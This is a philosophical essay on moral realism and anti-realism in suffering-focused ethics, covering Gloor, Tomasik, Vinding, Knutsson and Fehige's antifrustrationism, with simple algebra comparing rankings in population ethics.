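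Peter Railton, a naturalist about ethics, says that what is good for a person is what she would want if she had full information, and that morality concerns what would be good for everyone from an impartial point of view. Gloor grants that there are facts of this kind. But he objects that "full information" and "impartial" can each mean many things, and that Railton's account doesn't settle whether creating new happy beings is good, the question Gloor's traveller faced in choosing between the miserable planet and the empty one. If several interpretations are equally reasonable, there is no fact about which is correct, and a suffering-focused view may be one of several permissible answers.

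Gloor says he would call himself a realist if he became convinced of either of two things. One is what he calls the *One Compelling Axiology*, a complete theory of what is good and bad for beings and of what it means to do good for others. He would consider strong realism true if nearly all philosophically inclined people came to the same highly specific view under ideal conditions for reflection, including the advice of a well-intentioned superintelligence. Nobody can run this test yet, but he doubts that they would agree, because thoughtful people already hold incompatible theories of well-being that are each coherent and appealing.

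The other is *irreducible normativity*, meaning facts about what we have reason to do that can't be put in other terms and that apply to us regardless of what we want. Gloor doesn't see how such facts could exist apart from the physical world or how we could learn about them, and he isn't sure the idea means anything.

Gloor's first test is very demanding. Someone can think agony is bad as a matter of fact without thinking there is a correct answer about ants or infinite universes, so disagreement over those questions is no evidence against that view. His argument from disagreement therefore threatens Vinding's second premise, about priority, but not the first.

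### Why realists and anti-realists talk past each other

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing a dispute by banning the disputed word. For example, two people might argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Once they can't say "sound", one talks about vibrations in the air and the other about hearing, and they find that they never disagreed.

When we ban "ought" and "bad", by contrast, a realist and an anti-realist may agree on every other fact about a torture chamber, yet the realist will insist that they still disagree about something. Chalmers calls ideas like these *bedrock concepts* because they can't be explained in more basic terms. If Gloor offers to replace "bad" with "what I would oppose after reflection", the realist thinks he has changed the subject. Gloor thinks a realist who refuses every replacement hasn't said what standard she is using.

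When Gloor worked in animal advocacy, he noticed that arguments that convinced some people seemed irrelevant to others. He thought of morality as making the world better for every being that matters. Many others thought of it as a set of rules that people could agree on in order to live together, which may give animals no claims. For a long time he shared the realist's assumption and was sure that one side had misunderstood what morality is. He now compares the two sides to people looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A statement about the duck, such as that its beak is closed, can be true or false, but it makes no sense to ask whether the drawing is really a duck.

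The comparison with an ambiguous drawing makes the choice seem a little less pressing than it is. We never have to settle on one way of seeing the drawing, but someone has to decide whether to build the next pig farm. Gloor would agree, and would add that the facts about pigs don't determine what we should decide. A realist would answer that a pig's pain is not one of several ways of looking at the pig. This returns them to their basic disagreement about whether suffering matters regardless of whether we care about it.

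### Reducing suffering as a life goal

Gloor's alternative starts from *life goals*, the aims a person commits to and organises her life around. She might look into the facts about farming and future technology, test her reactions to cases like the week of torture followed by forty years of bliss, and ask which of those reactions she would keep after hearing the best arguments against them. If she still most wants to work on preventing suffering, she can adopt that as her goal without having to show that everyone else is obliged to adopt it.

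Suppose two sisters do all this together and come to agree on every fact. One decides to spend her career preventing extreme suffering, and the other wants to help humanity explore the stars. On Gloor's view, neither is necessarily making a mistake. But the first sister can still go wrong if she funds a project that increases suffering, or if she adopted her goal because of a false belief that she would want corrected.

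In the introduction to his essays on anti-realism, Gloor says that falsely believing in moral realism can have practical effects. People may accept conclusions they find repugnant because a neat theory seems to require it. They may also wait passively for the moral truth instead of forming convictions. A realist who learns that equally careful people disagree with her probably ought to move towards their views, whereas someone choosing a life goal doesn't always have to. Tomasik similarly says that if he thought there was a right answer, he might dismiss some of his intuitions as faulty and force his ethics to be more abstract and concise.

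Subjectivism is convenient for a small movement with unusual values because it lets suffering-focused people stay calm when the majority disagrees with them. But it also removes a safeguard, since someone who reaches a cruel goal through reflection can stay just as calm when everyone objects.

### Metaethical fanaticism

One response is to admit that realism is unlikely and bet on it anyway. Gloor calls the extreme form of this "metaethical fanaticism" and wrote a dialogue about someone who acts as if realism were true however unlikely it seems. The reasoning is that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by assuming it is true.

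In *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, Huemer (2013) uses a related idea to argue for moral realism. Realism might be true, and we broadly agree on at least some of what we would be obliged to do if it were, so we have a reason to do those things now. Huemer says this is itself an objective moral reason, so at least one such reason exists.

Tomasik answers the bet on moral realism rather than the proof. At first he thought realism was too confused to bet on, like praying to an all-good square circle in the hope of an infinite reward. But he takes seriously the possibility that he is the confused one. In a survey he cites, 56.4% of professional philosophers favoured moral realism and 27.7% anti-realism. Religion can't explain most of the support for realism, since 72.8% were atheists. But if modesty requires him to give realism a chance, it also requires anyone betting on realism to take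 anti-realists seriously, most of whom think that things still matter to them without moral facts.

A little algebra shows how much this changes. Let $P$ be the probability that realism is true, and let $N$ be the probability that nothing matters if realism is false. Suppose realism favours one action by an amount $r$, and the agent's own concerns favour another by an amount $c$. Then she should follow realism only if

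$$P\,r > (1-P)(1-N)\,c.$$

The fanatic assumes that $N = 1$. The right-hand side is then zero, and any chance of realism is enough. But if $N$ is 0.5, she has something to lose, and if $P$ is 0.02, which matches Tomasik's 98% for anti-realism, $r$ has to be more than 24.5 times as large as $c$. Tomasik points out that there is no definite exchange rate between values of such different kinds, so a determined fanatic can always claim that $r$ is enormous.

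Tomasik admits that the bet may work for someone who cares only about the moral truth, but says that caring only about that is itself a subjective choice. In Gloor's terms, such a person has a life goal like anyone else's, except that she thinks the moral truth she is pursuing probably doesn't exist.

### The objection from mere taste

Many people first object that subjectivism makes opposing torture much like disliking olives. On the *Moral realism vs. anti-realism* thread, a user called Ubuntu argued that you can correct somebody who thinks that 3 + 3 = 4, but you can't criticise him for preferring Mozart to Bach, because that is a matter of taste. If there are no objective moral truths, Ubuntu said, you can't criticise a murderer either, though you can lock him up or appeal to his self-interest. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* calls anti-realism "wildly implausible", and a realist in the EA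 Forum's *Debate* on whether morality is objective complains that some forms of anti-realism make "torture is wrong" neither true nor false, when it plainly seems true.

Subjectivists usually reply that a moral concern is stronger than a taste, survives reflection and lasts. Tomasik says that the thought "murder is wrong" feels different from "I like chocolate". He also says that by age 19 he had reached the core of his view, that reducing extreme suffering is overwhelmingly important, and that he has since revised it only slightly, apart from some revisions he had to make after changing his view of consciousness.

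Strength of feeling is not a sufficient test, because a football fan may feel more about a lost final than about a famine. Tomasik himself gives a reason to doubt stability as a test too. In his informal experience, it is almost impossible to change anyone's moral views after the age of about 25, whatever those views are. A conviction held since the age of 19 may therefore have lasted because it survived many good objections, or because it became fixed before the person heard them.

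We can reason about moral feelings in a way we mostly can't reason about a taste for olives, and Tomasik offers a simple model of how. Suppose someone's feeling about murder is −10, and the link in her mind between abortion and murder has a strength of 2. Her feeling about abortion then moves by −20. If an argument convinces her that abortion isn't murder, the link drops to zero and the feeling fades. This model describes how an argument can change a feeling, but not why a person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has made an error. Tomasik also doubts that reflection leads everyone to the same values. Studying philosophy may lead a person to one set of values and studying biology to another, and he sees no neutral way to choose between them.

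The usual reply leaves out another difference, which is what the attitude is about. A man on a diet might gladly take a pill that removes his taste for chocolate, because it would leave him with no problem. Tomasik would have good reason to refuse a pill that removes his concern about torture, because the torture would go on and he would no longer be trying to stop it. His concern is for the victims, not his own peace of mind. This difference doesn't require any moral facts. Tomasik himself, however, defends keeping the special feeling of morality by comparing it to chocolate, which we don't stop liking when we learn that evolution could have wired us to enjoy elephant dung.

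A subjectivist can't tell a man that he has made a mistake if he knows exactly what happens in a torture chamber, has thought about it for years, holds no inconsistent views and remains indifferent. She can still oppose him, try to change his feelings and keep him away from power. A realist can say that he is wrong, though she might not move him either. Peter Hurford, another user of the board, analysed "you ought to give to animal charities" as roughly "giving to animal charities is likely to do the most to reduce suffering". The indifferent man can agree with that sentence and still not give. Tomasik suspects that people began to say "absolute morality commands you" because it persuades better than "pretty please".

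## Can a subjectivist say that suffering is intrinsically bad?

Some suffering-focused writers reject moral realism but still write as though suffering were bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Tomasik, a self-described non-realist, finds extreme suffering horrible in a way that no good can match. Knutsson (2023), in *My moral view*, holds that degradation, ruined lives and some other things "make the world worse (in themselves)", though extreme suffering matters most. He doesn't call himself an anti-realist, but he says that once he has all the empirical facts, he wouldn't usually wonder whether a moral claim is true, only how far he agrees with it. It isn't obvious how anyone's agreement could make something bad in itself.

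### What the groups profess

Neither the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) nor the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) seems to have adopted an official position on metaethics. Gloor's essays on moral anti-realism are in CLR's *Publications*, but under his own name. On the institute's old mission page, Gloor wrote of "a future guided by careful ethical reflection", which realists and anti-realists can both want. In announcing its *Essay contest* on space expansion, CRS puts "we believe" before its claim that everyone's suffering matters equally. People with any of the metaethical views described so far could hold that moral belief, except perhaps a strict error theorist.

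CRS would have trouble agreeing on much more, because its co-founder Vinding is a realist, its adviser Tomasik is not, and Knutsson mostly prefers to avoid the theory. Vinding's statements on the objective badness of suffering and Tomasik's on moral emotions reflect a disagreement between two people. They would support a charge of inconsistency only if the same person had made both.

### The LessWrong exchange of 2013

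In 2013, a commenter on Tomasik's CEV essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, asked why people there thought it so important to reduce the total amount of suffering. If morality rests on intuitions, the commenter said, it is odd to care so much about people too numerous to sympathise with.

A user called benthamite answered that direct acquaintance with intense suffering reveals it as "a state of affairs that ought not to exist". Benthamite didn't need to empathise with other people to recognise that their suffering should be relieved too. Benthamite guessed that Tomasik would disagree and say that he "just cares".

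Another commenter, who knew that benthamite had abandoned moral realism, asked what would stop other people from arguing in the same way. Someone might say that when her preference is frustrated, she comes to see this as a state of affairs that ought not to exist, and someone else might say the same about the violation of a duty. The commenter granted that we may be less directly acquainted with frustrated preferences and violated duties than with intense suffering, but asked whether that was enough to single out pleasure and suffering.

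Tomasik, replying for himself, wrote, "Preventing suffering is what I care about," and said he would try to get other people to care about it, partly by inventing thought experiments. He said he had come to care because of suffering in his own life, strong empathy when he sees it in others, and other factors in his development, not because of the thought experiments. The questioner replied that this was already clear and that the question was whether benthamite agreed.

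Tomasik's answer is consistent because he explains how he came to care about suffering without claiming to have discovered anything. But a person whose upbringing left her outraged by broken promises can give the same kind of answer, and Tomasik's reply makes suffering special only to people like him. Benthamite's words are harder to reconcile with anti-realism, because "recognize" and "come to see" describe finding something out.

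### "Even if nobody minded it"

The sentence "This agony would be bad even if nobody minded it" helps to separate the things an anti-realist might mean by calling suffering intrinsically bad. If the agony is a prisoner's, "nobody" might include the prisoner, or it might mean only "nobody else".

If it includes the prisoner, the sentence may not describe anything possible. Hare (1964), in *Pain and Evil*, discussed whether "pain" names a bare sensation or also implies that the person dislikes it. He noticed that we call a stinging or pricking sensation "pain" when it is intense enough for us to dislike, and are somewhat tempted to call it that even when we don't dislike it. "Agony" implies dislike more clearly. The patients on morphine who still felt their pain but no longer cared about it don't seem to have been in agony. If minding is part of suffering, nobody can be in agony without minding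 it. Hewitt wouldn't want to assert the sentence in this sense either, since she thinks the bare sensation is harmless.

The useful test is whether the agony would be bad if nobody *but the prisoner* minded it. A realist may feel that the prisoner's minding is enough to make it bad. The prisoner's state includes an aversion to that very state, so wherever it occurs, something is bad from the point of view of whoever is in it. Ryan Carey suggested something similar on the *Moral realism vs. anti-realism* thread. He wrote that if there is any real morality, goodness will be subjective only because it is located in somebody's consciousness, not because it depends on personal opinion.

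A subjectivist can agree that the prisoner minds and that this is true whatever the guard thinks. But it is a truth about the prisoner's psychology, and the guard can accept it without acting. Concluding that the guard has a reason to act takes a further step, the one the receptionist refused to take in the dentist's waiting room. Knutsson takes this step as a moral commitment. He agrees with Vinding that we should "side with the evaluations" of those who are worst off, and finds something morally appropriate about not implying that they are wrong. He also cites a proposal of Tomasik's, roughly that nothing can outweigh suffering so bad that the person, at that moment, would refuse to continue it for later rewards. Although this conclusion sounds like a realist's, the proposal rests on the sufferer's own attitude and a decision by the rest of us to respect it.

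The word "would" is also ambiguous. Let $w$ be the imagined situation in which everyone but the prisoner is indifferent, including the person who is now speaking. Let $s_0$ be the speaker's actual values, and let $s_w$ be the values she would have in $w$. Write $B(w,s)$ for "the agony in $w$ is bad by the values $s$". Then

$$B(w,s_0)\ \text{is true, but}\ B(w,s_w)\ \text{is false.}$$

The speaker objects to agony everywhere, including in places where nobody objects to it, so the imagined agony is bad by her actual values. If she had become as indifferent as everyone else, it would not be bad by her new values. A realist claims more than $B(w,s_0)$, namely that the agony is bad in $w$ and that anyone in $w$ who thinks otherwise is mistaken, whatever their values.

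### Bad for its own sake

On the weakest reading, "intrinsically" means "not only because of its effects", which is what Knutsson means by *final* value. A subjectivist can easily call agony intrinsically bad in this sense, because she objects to the prisoner's agony itself and would still object if it had no effects. She can also assert the test sentence, as long as she means $B(w,s_0)$.

The subjectivist gives up another ordinary meaning of "intrinsic". Some philosophers reserve the word for value that a thing has purely because of its own nature. In the paper that Knutsson cites for his definition, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish this from value for a thing's own sake. A widow may treasure a cheap ring for its own sake, with no thought of selling or even wearing it, yet an identical ring from the same shop would mean nothing to her. Its value therefore depends on something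 outside the ring. If the badness of agony depends on the attitudes of the person judging it, then agony is likewise bad for its own sake but not purely because of its own nature.

A user called rehoot conflated these two meanings on the *Moral realism vs. anti-realism* thread, arguing that without objective morality there is no basis for the intrinsic value of happiness, well-being or anything else. Rehoot had kept believing in the intrinsic value of life for a long time without evidence, for fear of having to conclude that there was nothing wrong with killing babies. Rehoot eventually gave it up, adding "and I do not kill babies". But rehoot only had to give up the belief that life has value independently of anyone's attitudes. A person can do that and still value babies for their own sake, as rehoot presumably did.

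### Expressing an attitude

For an expressivist, "this agony is bad" expresses opposition to the agony rather than describing anyone's opinions, including the speaker's. The test sentence then expresses opposition to agony in every situation, including the one in which nobody else cares. The philosopher Simon Blackburn called the project of recovering realist-sounding sentences in this way *quasi-realism*.

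The expressivist reading has an advantage over the subjectivist's. An expressivist can explain why the agony is bad by talking only about the prisoner, while a subjectivist seems to have to mention her own concerns at some point. Knutsson answers in much the same way as the expressivist when he says that an experience is morally important partly because of what it is like to have it.

But anyone with a firm enough attitude can do the same. A torturer can say that this agony would be *good* even if everybody minded it, and he expresses his attitude just as properly as she expresses hers. So the words "even if nobody minded it" show how far the speaker's opposition extends, but they don't give anyone else a reason to share it.

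It is also unclear who counts as an expressivist. In an online discussion, Knutsson observed that metaethical theories are nearly always claims about what moral statements mean in general, not about what one speaker means by them. Tomasik made a general claim when he wrote that moral statements express the speaker's emotions. If he is right, then Vinding is also expressing an emotion when he calls suffering objectively bad, and is mistaken about what his own sentence means. If Tomasik was describing only his own usage, he and Vinding may not be disagreeing when Tomasik says that suffering is bad and Vinding says that it is objectively bad. Jesper Östman, another user of the old message board, doubted general claims of this kind because, as far as he knew, nobody had based one on solid research into how people use moral words. He also thought that different groups might use them differently.

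### Speaking from inside a moral outlook

Hurford called himself a realist in one sense and an anti-realist in another. He thinks that there are purely descriptive facts about what satisfies a given moral standard, but that no standard has authority over the others and we choose between them by personal preference.

On this view, "suffering is intrinsically bad" is a claim made within a suffering-focused outlook, not a claim about the basis for that outlook. If the standard counts agony wherever it occurs, then the prisoner's agony is bad by that standard even if the guard is indifferent to it. In the same way, a chess king can be in check without either player noticing. The test sentence is therefore true, and the speaker can assert it without mentioning her feelings.

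But judgments made by other standards can be just as true. Suppose that, by a rival standard, only breaking an agreement is bad. If nobody ever agreed to spare the prisoner, his agony isn't bad by that standard, and this is as true as the opposite verdict was by the earlier standard. Hurford accepts this and says that rival moral systems remain true whatever we feel about them.

The user xodarap replied that some systems fit the world better than others. He imagined proving a theorem to someone who doubts every step. He derives each step from something more basic, until he reaches the principles of logic and can only say that a system without them doesn't cohere with the world. He thinks the same is true of ethics. His reply would help a suffering-focused writer only if something about the world favoured a standard centred on agony over one centred on agreements, and a writer who claims that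 is defending realism.

### Partial realism

A writer might also be a partial realist, who means the test sentence exactly as a realist does and denies only that every moral question has an answer. On this view, agony really is bad, but no fact settles how many headaches are as bad as one broken leg, or how much joy would make up for either. Both claims can be true, just as some men are definitely bald even though no fact settles how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld similarly thinks that a given state of suffering may have no precise place on a scale of moral importance.

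Partial realists can assert the test sentence without reinterpreting any of it. But like realists, they must then explain how anyone knows about this badness and why it concerns people who don't feel it. They also stop being anti-realists in the strict sense, even if they still call themselves that. Gloor's first test for realism makes this easy to miss, since someone can fail it and still believe in one far-reaching moral fact. If that fact gives everyone a reason to act, regardless of what they want, it looks like the irreducible normativity that Gloor rejects.

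An anti-realist might call it a moral fact that more suffering is worse than less, other things being equal, meaning that virtually nobody disputes it. This sounds like partial realism but is a different position, as the test sentence shows. In the imagined situation everybody but the prisoner is indifferent, so the speaker cannot appeal to agreement and has to rely on her own actual values, like any other subjectivist.

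Partial realism doesn't give priority to suffering either. Tomasik told the LessWrong commenters that his exchange rate between pain and pleasure is higher than most people's, and a partial realist may leave this kind of trade-off open. She could adopt Tomasik's rate or a classical utilitarian's without making a mistake. Vinding also leaves some comparisons open, but his second premise requires a fact about how extreme suffering compares with everything else.

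### Why the ambiguity persists

Leaving metaethics vague has practical benefits for a small movement. The Foundational Research Institute called suffering-focused ethics an "umbrella term", which leaves room for many moral views. In a 2023 appeal for funds, the Center on Long-Term Risk said donors might support work on s-risks because they combine suffering-focused ethics with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a top moral priority, or simply because they think the expected value of the future isn't high enough. An organisation that recruits people with different moral views has little to gain from asking them to agree on metaethics too. This explains why the groups are silent, but not why a single author would endorse subjectivism and also call suffering intrinsically bad.

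People also use moral language because it persuades. On the message board, Hurford said that we could drop it in analysis and talk about what reduces suffering. But he thought we should still use it in public for its psychological impact, and Tomasik agreed. It can motivate the person who uses it too. A user called Pat professed a belief in moral realism, which he called his secular religion, "for instrumental reasons". Without it, he said, he might talk himself into working part-time, meditating and watching films.

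Knutsson's more principled reason for not going into foundations is that he wants a morality light on theory. He thinks overarching theories do damage because their followers accept monstrous conclusions on the grounds that every theory has some, and may come to see the monstrous acts as desirable. Or they hesitate over plainly immoral behaviour because they can't work out its total consequences. He would rather rely on modest principles, such as Clark Wolf's *Misery Principle*, according to which we shouldn't respond to people's misery by creating extra happy people to counterbalance it. He also thinks we should be honest and considerate, and not merely because this has good effects. Where such considerations conflict, he weighs them case by case.

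He admits that this leaves him little direct argument. In his experience, the positive case for any moral view, including his own, soon comes down to what a person finds reasonable. So when he writes that something makes the world worse in itself, he may be signalling that he has no further argument, and a theory of moral truth wouldn't add much for him. He also prefers "worse" to "bad", because he finds it easier to understand comparisons between outcomes than claims that something is good or bad outright. He might say that the world with the prisoner's agony is worse than the same world without it, even if nobody else minds. He then doesn't have to say where good ends and bad begins, but a sceptic can still ask what makes one world worse than the other.

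Parts of Knutsson's view carry heavy commitments. He shares Vinding's doubt about positive value, but also holds that an empty world is the best possible one. His practical advice doesn't depend on this claim, but most people will strongly disagree with it, and his own strong agreement gives them no reason to change their minds.

### When the charge of inconsistency holds

Realists suspect that anti-realists keep using moral language after giving up the belief behind it. *Debate morality is objective* compares them to religious liberals who say that God exists but mean that there is love in the world. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the audience understands the words. A churchgoer who hears "God exists" expects a being who might answer prayers. A reader who sees "suffering is intrinsically bad" may expect a fact that holds whatever anyone wants. She may also take it to mean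 only that suffering is bad apart from its effects, in which case nobody has misled her. But the comparison is fair to writers who choose moral language *because* it sounds objective, since they are counting on readers to expect such a fact.

The same critic argues that, for anti-realists, whether someone has a reason to care about something must always depend on what they actually care about. Suppose a man knows that he will be in agony next year and doesn't mind at all today. A subjectivist can say that his future agony is bad by her own values, but not that he has a reason to prevent it, unless something he already cares about gives him one. This implication is unwelcome, and of the readings above only partial realism avoids it, but it doesn't make subjectivism contradictory.

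Someone contradicts herself if she says both that all badness depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging and that agony is bad purely by its own nature. She has to either use "intrinsic" in a weaker sense or give up one of the two claims. Benthamite's answer has a related problem. If "ought not to exist" only expresses an attitude, then acquaintance with suffering may have caused the attitude, but it isn't evidence that the attitude is correct, and people who don't share it haven't overlooked anything.

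Inconsistency is most damaging when the case for prioritizing suffering over happiness depends on it. If a subjectivist follows Gloor in doubting that happiness is intrinsically good, because its value may depend on someone valuing it, she has to apply the same rule to suffering. She can consistently reply that the two cases differ, because nobody can be in agony without being against it, while people often enjoy a pleasure without wanting more of it. But the asymmetry then depends on a psychological claim about suffering and pleasure, and she needs evidence for it.

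## Preference-based views: only frustration counts

Some defenders of an asymmetry base it on preferences rather than on how agony and pleasure feel. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He holds that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. A frustrated preference is worse than either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* page quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

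### Kate and the red tree

In Fehige's main example, someone paints a tree red and then gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has an extra preference, and it is satisfied. If satisfied preferences were good in themselves, doing this would improve the world, and repeating it would improve the world further. That seems absurd. The pill does no harm either, so a world with the extra satisfied preference seems exactly as good as a world without it.

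Suppose that nobody has painted the tree. Kate takes the pill, which makes her want a red tree, but she sees a green one, so the pill has made things worse for her. The pill can therefore harm her but cannot benefit her. The asymmetry follows without any reference to suffering.

The condition "other things being equal" matters a great deal here. If Kate is bored and the red tree delights her, the pill has helped her, but Fehige can attribute this to her existing wish not to be bored. Satisfying her new preference may seem worthless because the preference is rather silly. If the pill had given her a love of music in a house full of records, many people would say that her life had improved, though an antifrustrationist would ask whether she already wanted a richer life. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different versions of negative utilitarianism"),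 removes this complication by asking whether someone whose preferences are all satisfied, and who has no wish for new ones, should welcome another just because it can be satisfied too. It is hard to see why they should, but it is also hard to trust our intuitions about someone who lacks nothing, since none of us has met such a person.

### Preferences as debts

Peter Singer had already used a similar idea in 1980 to address a problem about killing. He was defending preference utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) describes a defence of meat eating called the replaceability argument, which writers such as Michael Pollan have revived. Meat eaters cause a pig's death, but their demand for meat also causes farmers to breed another. If the second pig's life is as pleasant as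 the rest of the first pig's life would have been, the benefit to the second makes up for the loss to the first.

If satisfied preferences are good in themselves, the same argument seems to apply to people. Someone could kill a woman, frustrating all her plans, and make up for it by creating another person whose plans succeed. Singer answered that creating a preference is like running up a debt, and satisfying it only pays the debt off. The new person's success therefore can't make up for the dead woman's frustrated plans, just as taking out a second loan and repaying it doesn't make up for defaulting on the first.

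McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that this "debit view" is untenable for several reasons. An obvious objection to the comparison with debts is that people borrow money to buy things. A couple who have paid off their mortgage own a house, so they are better off than if they had never borrowed. Perhaps wanting something and getting it also leaves a person with more than she had before. To rule this out, an antifrustrationist has to say that what she gains matters only because somebody wants it. Fehige starts from that assumption, and the comparison with debts doesn't support it.

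### Comparing whole worlds

For a single preference $p$, the ranking is

$$p \text{ satisfied} \;\sim\; \text{no } p \;\succ\; p \text{ frustrated},$$

where $\sim$ means "equally good" and $\succ$ means "better than". This does not yet tell us how to compare whole worlds, because we also need a way to add up frustrations. *Negative preference utilitarians*, who think we should minimise the frustration of preferences, add up their strengths. Let $S$ be the total strength of the satisfied preferences in a world and $F$ the total strength of the frustrated ones. A symmetric count gives the world a score of $S - F$, while the antifrustrationist count gives it $-F$.

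Suppose a world contains 1,000 people, each with 100 equally strong preferences, 99 of which are satisfied. Then $S$ is 99,000 and $F$ is 1,000. This world scores +98,000 on the symmetric count and −1,000 on the antifrustrationist count. An empty world scores 0 on both, so only the antifrustrationist count ranks the empty world higher.

The two counts agree more often than this suggests. If somebody satisfies the last preference of each of the 1,000 people, the scores rise to 100,000 and 0, so both counts show an improvement. Let $T = S + F$ be the total strength of all the preferences. Then

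$$S - F = T - 2F.$$

As long as $T$ stays the same, both counts rank worlds by $F$ alone. Their rankings can differ only when a choice changes how much wanting there is, such as when people have children, breed animals, settle other planets or hand out Kate's pill.

Antifrustrationism supports suffering-focused ethics only in part. Fricke points out that it allows the happiness of others to outweigh one person's suffering, much as classical utilitarianism does. If a man's wish to be rid of his pain has a strength of 1,000, and 1,001 people each have a wish of strength 1 for something that requires his pain to continue, antifrustrationism implies that it should continue. The view gives us a reason not to fill galaxies with satisfied people for the sake of their satisfaction, but it does not support Vinding's claim that extreme suffering matters more than anything else.

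### Why the view appeals to subjectivists

People who think that nothing matters unless it matters to somebody will naturally start from what beings want. If Kate has a wish that is frustrated, things have gone badly for her, but if she never has the wish, nobody misses its satisfaction.

Antifrustrationism also implies that creating and satisfying new preferences cannot justify frustrating existing ones. Suppose 100 villagers want to keep a wood, and a developer who wants to build a car park there can create 1,000 minds that want the car park too. If every preference has a strength of 1 and we ignore the developer's own, then on the symmetric count keeping the wood scores +100, while creating the minds and building the car park scores 1,000 − 100 = +900. On the antifrustrationist count, the scores are 0 and −100, so keeping the wood is better. But once the minds exist, keeping the wood would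 frustrate 1,000 preferences and building the car park only 100, so both counts would favour the car park.

Still, subjectivism does not entail antifrustrationism. A subjectivist may want there to be more satisfied people. The sister who hoped that humanity would explore the stars might want them full of people whose wishes come true. Creating such people would then be good by her values. An antifrustrationist would treat her hope as one preference among billions, but subjectivism does not require her to do so.

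A realist could equally well hold that a frustrated preference is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Fehige asks how good or bad a world is, which is a question of axiology, and his answer leaves the metaethics open. In one respect a realist is better placed to accept his view, because it counts strangers' preferences as well as our own, which a subjectivist has reason to do only if she cares about strangers. The receptionist who was indifferent to the man's toothache could also be indifferent to his frustrated preferences.

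### Cravings instead of preferences

Gloor's 2017 essay *Tranquilism* applies Fehige's ranking to experience, with cravings in place of preferences. Gloor defines a craving as a felt need for one's present experience to change. In his view, cravings make an experience worse, and an experience without any, like that of the meditating monks, is as good as one can be.

Antifrustrationism and tranquilism disagree about events that don't affect anyone's experience. Chao (2012), in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a friend who spreads vicious rumours about you all your life. You never find out, and nobody treats you any differently. An antifrustrationist counts this as bad for you because it frustrates your preference for loyal friends. By tranquilism's standard you lose nothing, because the rumours never disturb your experience. Chao also imagines somebody painlessly killing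 a hermit whom nobody knows. The killing frustrates the hermit's preference to go on living. Tranquilism provides no objection to it, so a tranquilist who thinks it is wrong needs another principle.

Tranquilism suits realists who argue from introspection. A person can feel a craving and, Hewitt would say, can also feel that it is bad. But nobody can learn by introspection that an unfelt frustration is bad, because there is no feeling to introspect.

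Teo Ajantaival calls views of this kind *minimalist axiologies*. On these views, a better outcome is one with less of something bad, such as suffering, craving or frustration, and nothing has positive value of its own. Knutsson (2024) traces the idea back to the Epicureans, who thought of pleasure as the absence of pain and trouble, and to Schopenhauer, who thought happiness was only the removal of a privation or a pain. But Fehige warned that antifrustrationism differs in important respects from the teachings of Schopenhauer, the Stoics and the Buddha. Critics often object that minimalism makes every life pointless. Minimalists can reply that a life without positive value of its own may still be well worth living for what it prevents, as a surgeon's might be.

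### Why an empty world comes out on top

The Center on Long-Term Risk once rated defending antifrustrationism 8 out of 10 as a research priority. Its page lists Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as the most interesting critics. Danielsson's title, *Between the Repugnant and the Gloomy?*, describes the difficulty well.

In the example of the 1,000 people, they get 99 of the 100 things they want, yet the antifrustrationist ranks their world below one with nobody in it. The ranking would be the same if they got 999,999 things out of a million. Even a world where they got everything they wanted would only be as good as the empty one. Fehige accepts this, writing that "nothing can be better than an empty world".

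He replies that one small frustration does not turn a very good life into a bad one, because the perfectly satisfied life was already neutral. He compares that life to a barrel filled to the rim. If you take out one glass, the barrel is a little less full, but it could not have been any fuller before. This is a good answer to the complaint that a tiny frustration makes an enormous difference, since each person in the example loses one point. But it won't persuade critics who think the 1,000 people have wonderful lives, because they never accepted that a life has an upper limit like the barrel's rim.

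Chao replies differently to a similar objection, about a world in which the only pain is a single paper cut. He says that we feel a loss at the thought that this world might never have existed only because we exist and are evaluating it. If it had never existed, nobody would have been there to feel the loss. That is true, but we can compare two worlds without living in either, as Chao himself does when he argues that it is sometimes preferable not to bring a person into existence.

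Others, like Knutsson, accept the conclusion. The philosopher Robert Huseby, whose own view has a similar implication, says he does "not find this very troubling".

Another problem is that small frustrations add up. Suppose one world contains a single person in torment, whose frustrations have a total strength of 1,000,000. Another contains 1,000,001 people who each have one frustrated wish of strength 1 and get everything else they want. Under antifrustrationism, the second world is worse. This is arguably a more embarrassing result for suffering-focused ethics than the empty world, because many mild frustrations outweigh one person's agony.

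Negative preference utilitarians could respond by giving severe frustrations lexical priority. Clark Wolf holds a similar view, which gives lexical priority to misery, and Knutsson thinks Wolf's work may be the most accurate in the field. But lexical priority again raises the question of where the threshold lies. It is also an addition to antifrustrationism, since nothing in the case of Kate supports it.

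The view also seems to imply that getting rid of a desire is as good as satisfying it. If an employee wants a promotion, his boss could promote him or secretly give him a pill that stops him caring about it. Either would end the frustration. An antifrustrationist can usually object to the pill, because most people strongly want others not to tamper with their desires. But the objection depends on the employee having that further desire, which a strong enough pill would also remove.

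### Arrhenius's conditions and the Repugnant Conclusion

Views in population ethics that count satisfied preferences or happiness as positive also have serious problems. One is Derek Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Fehige was among the first to formulate a harsher version, the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which the larger population also includes people in torment.

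The symmetric count implies it. The 1,000 people in the earlier example scored 98,000. A population of 1,000 tormented people at −1,000 each and 1,100,000 people at +1 each scores 1,100,000 − 1,000,000 = 100,000, so that count ranks it higher. An antifrustrationist ranks it far below the first population, because the torment alone brings its score to −1,000,000 or less.

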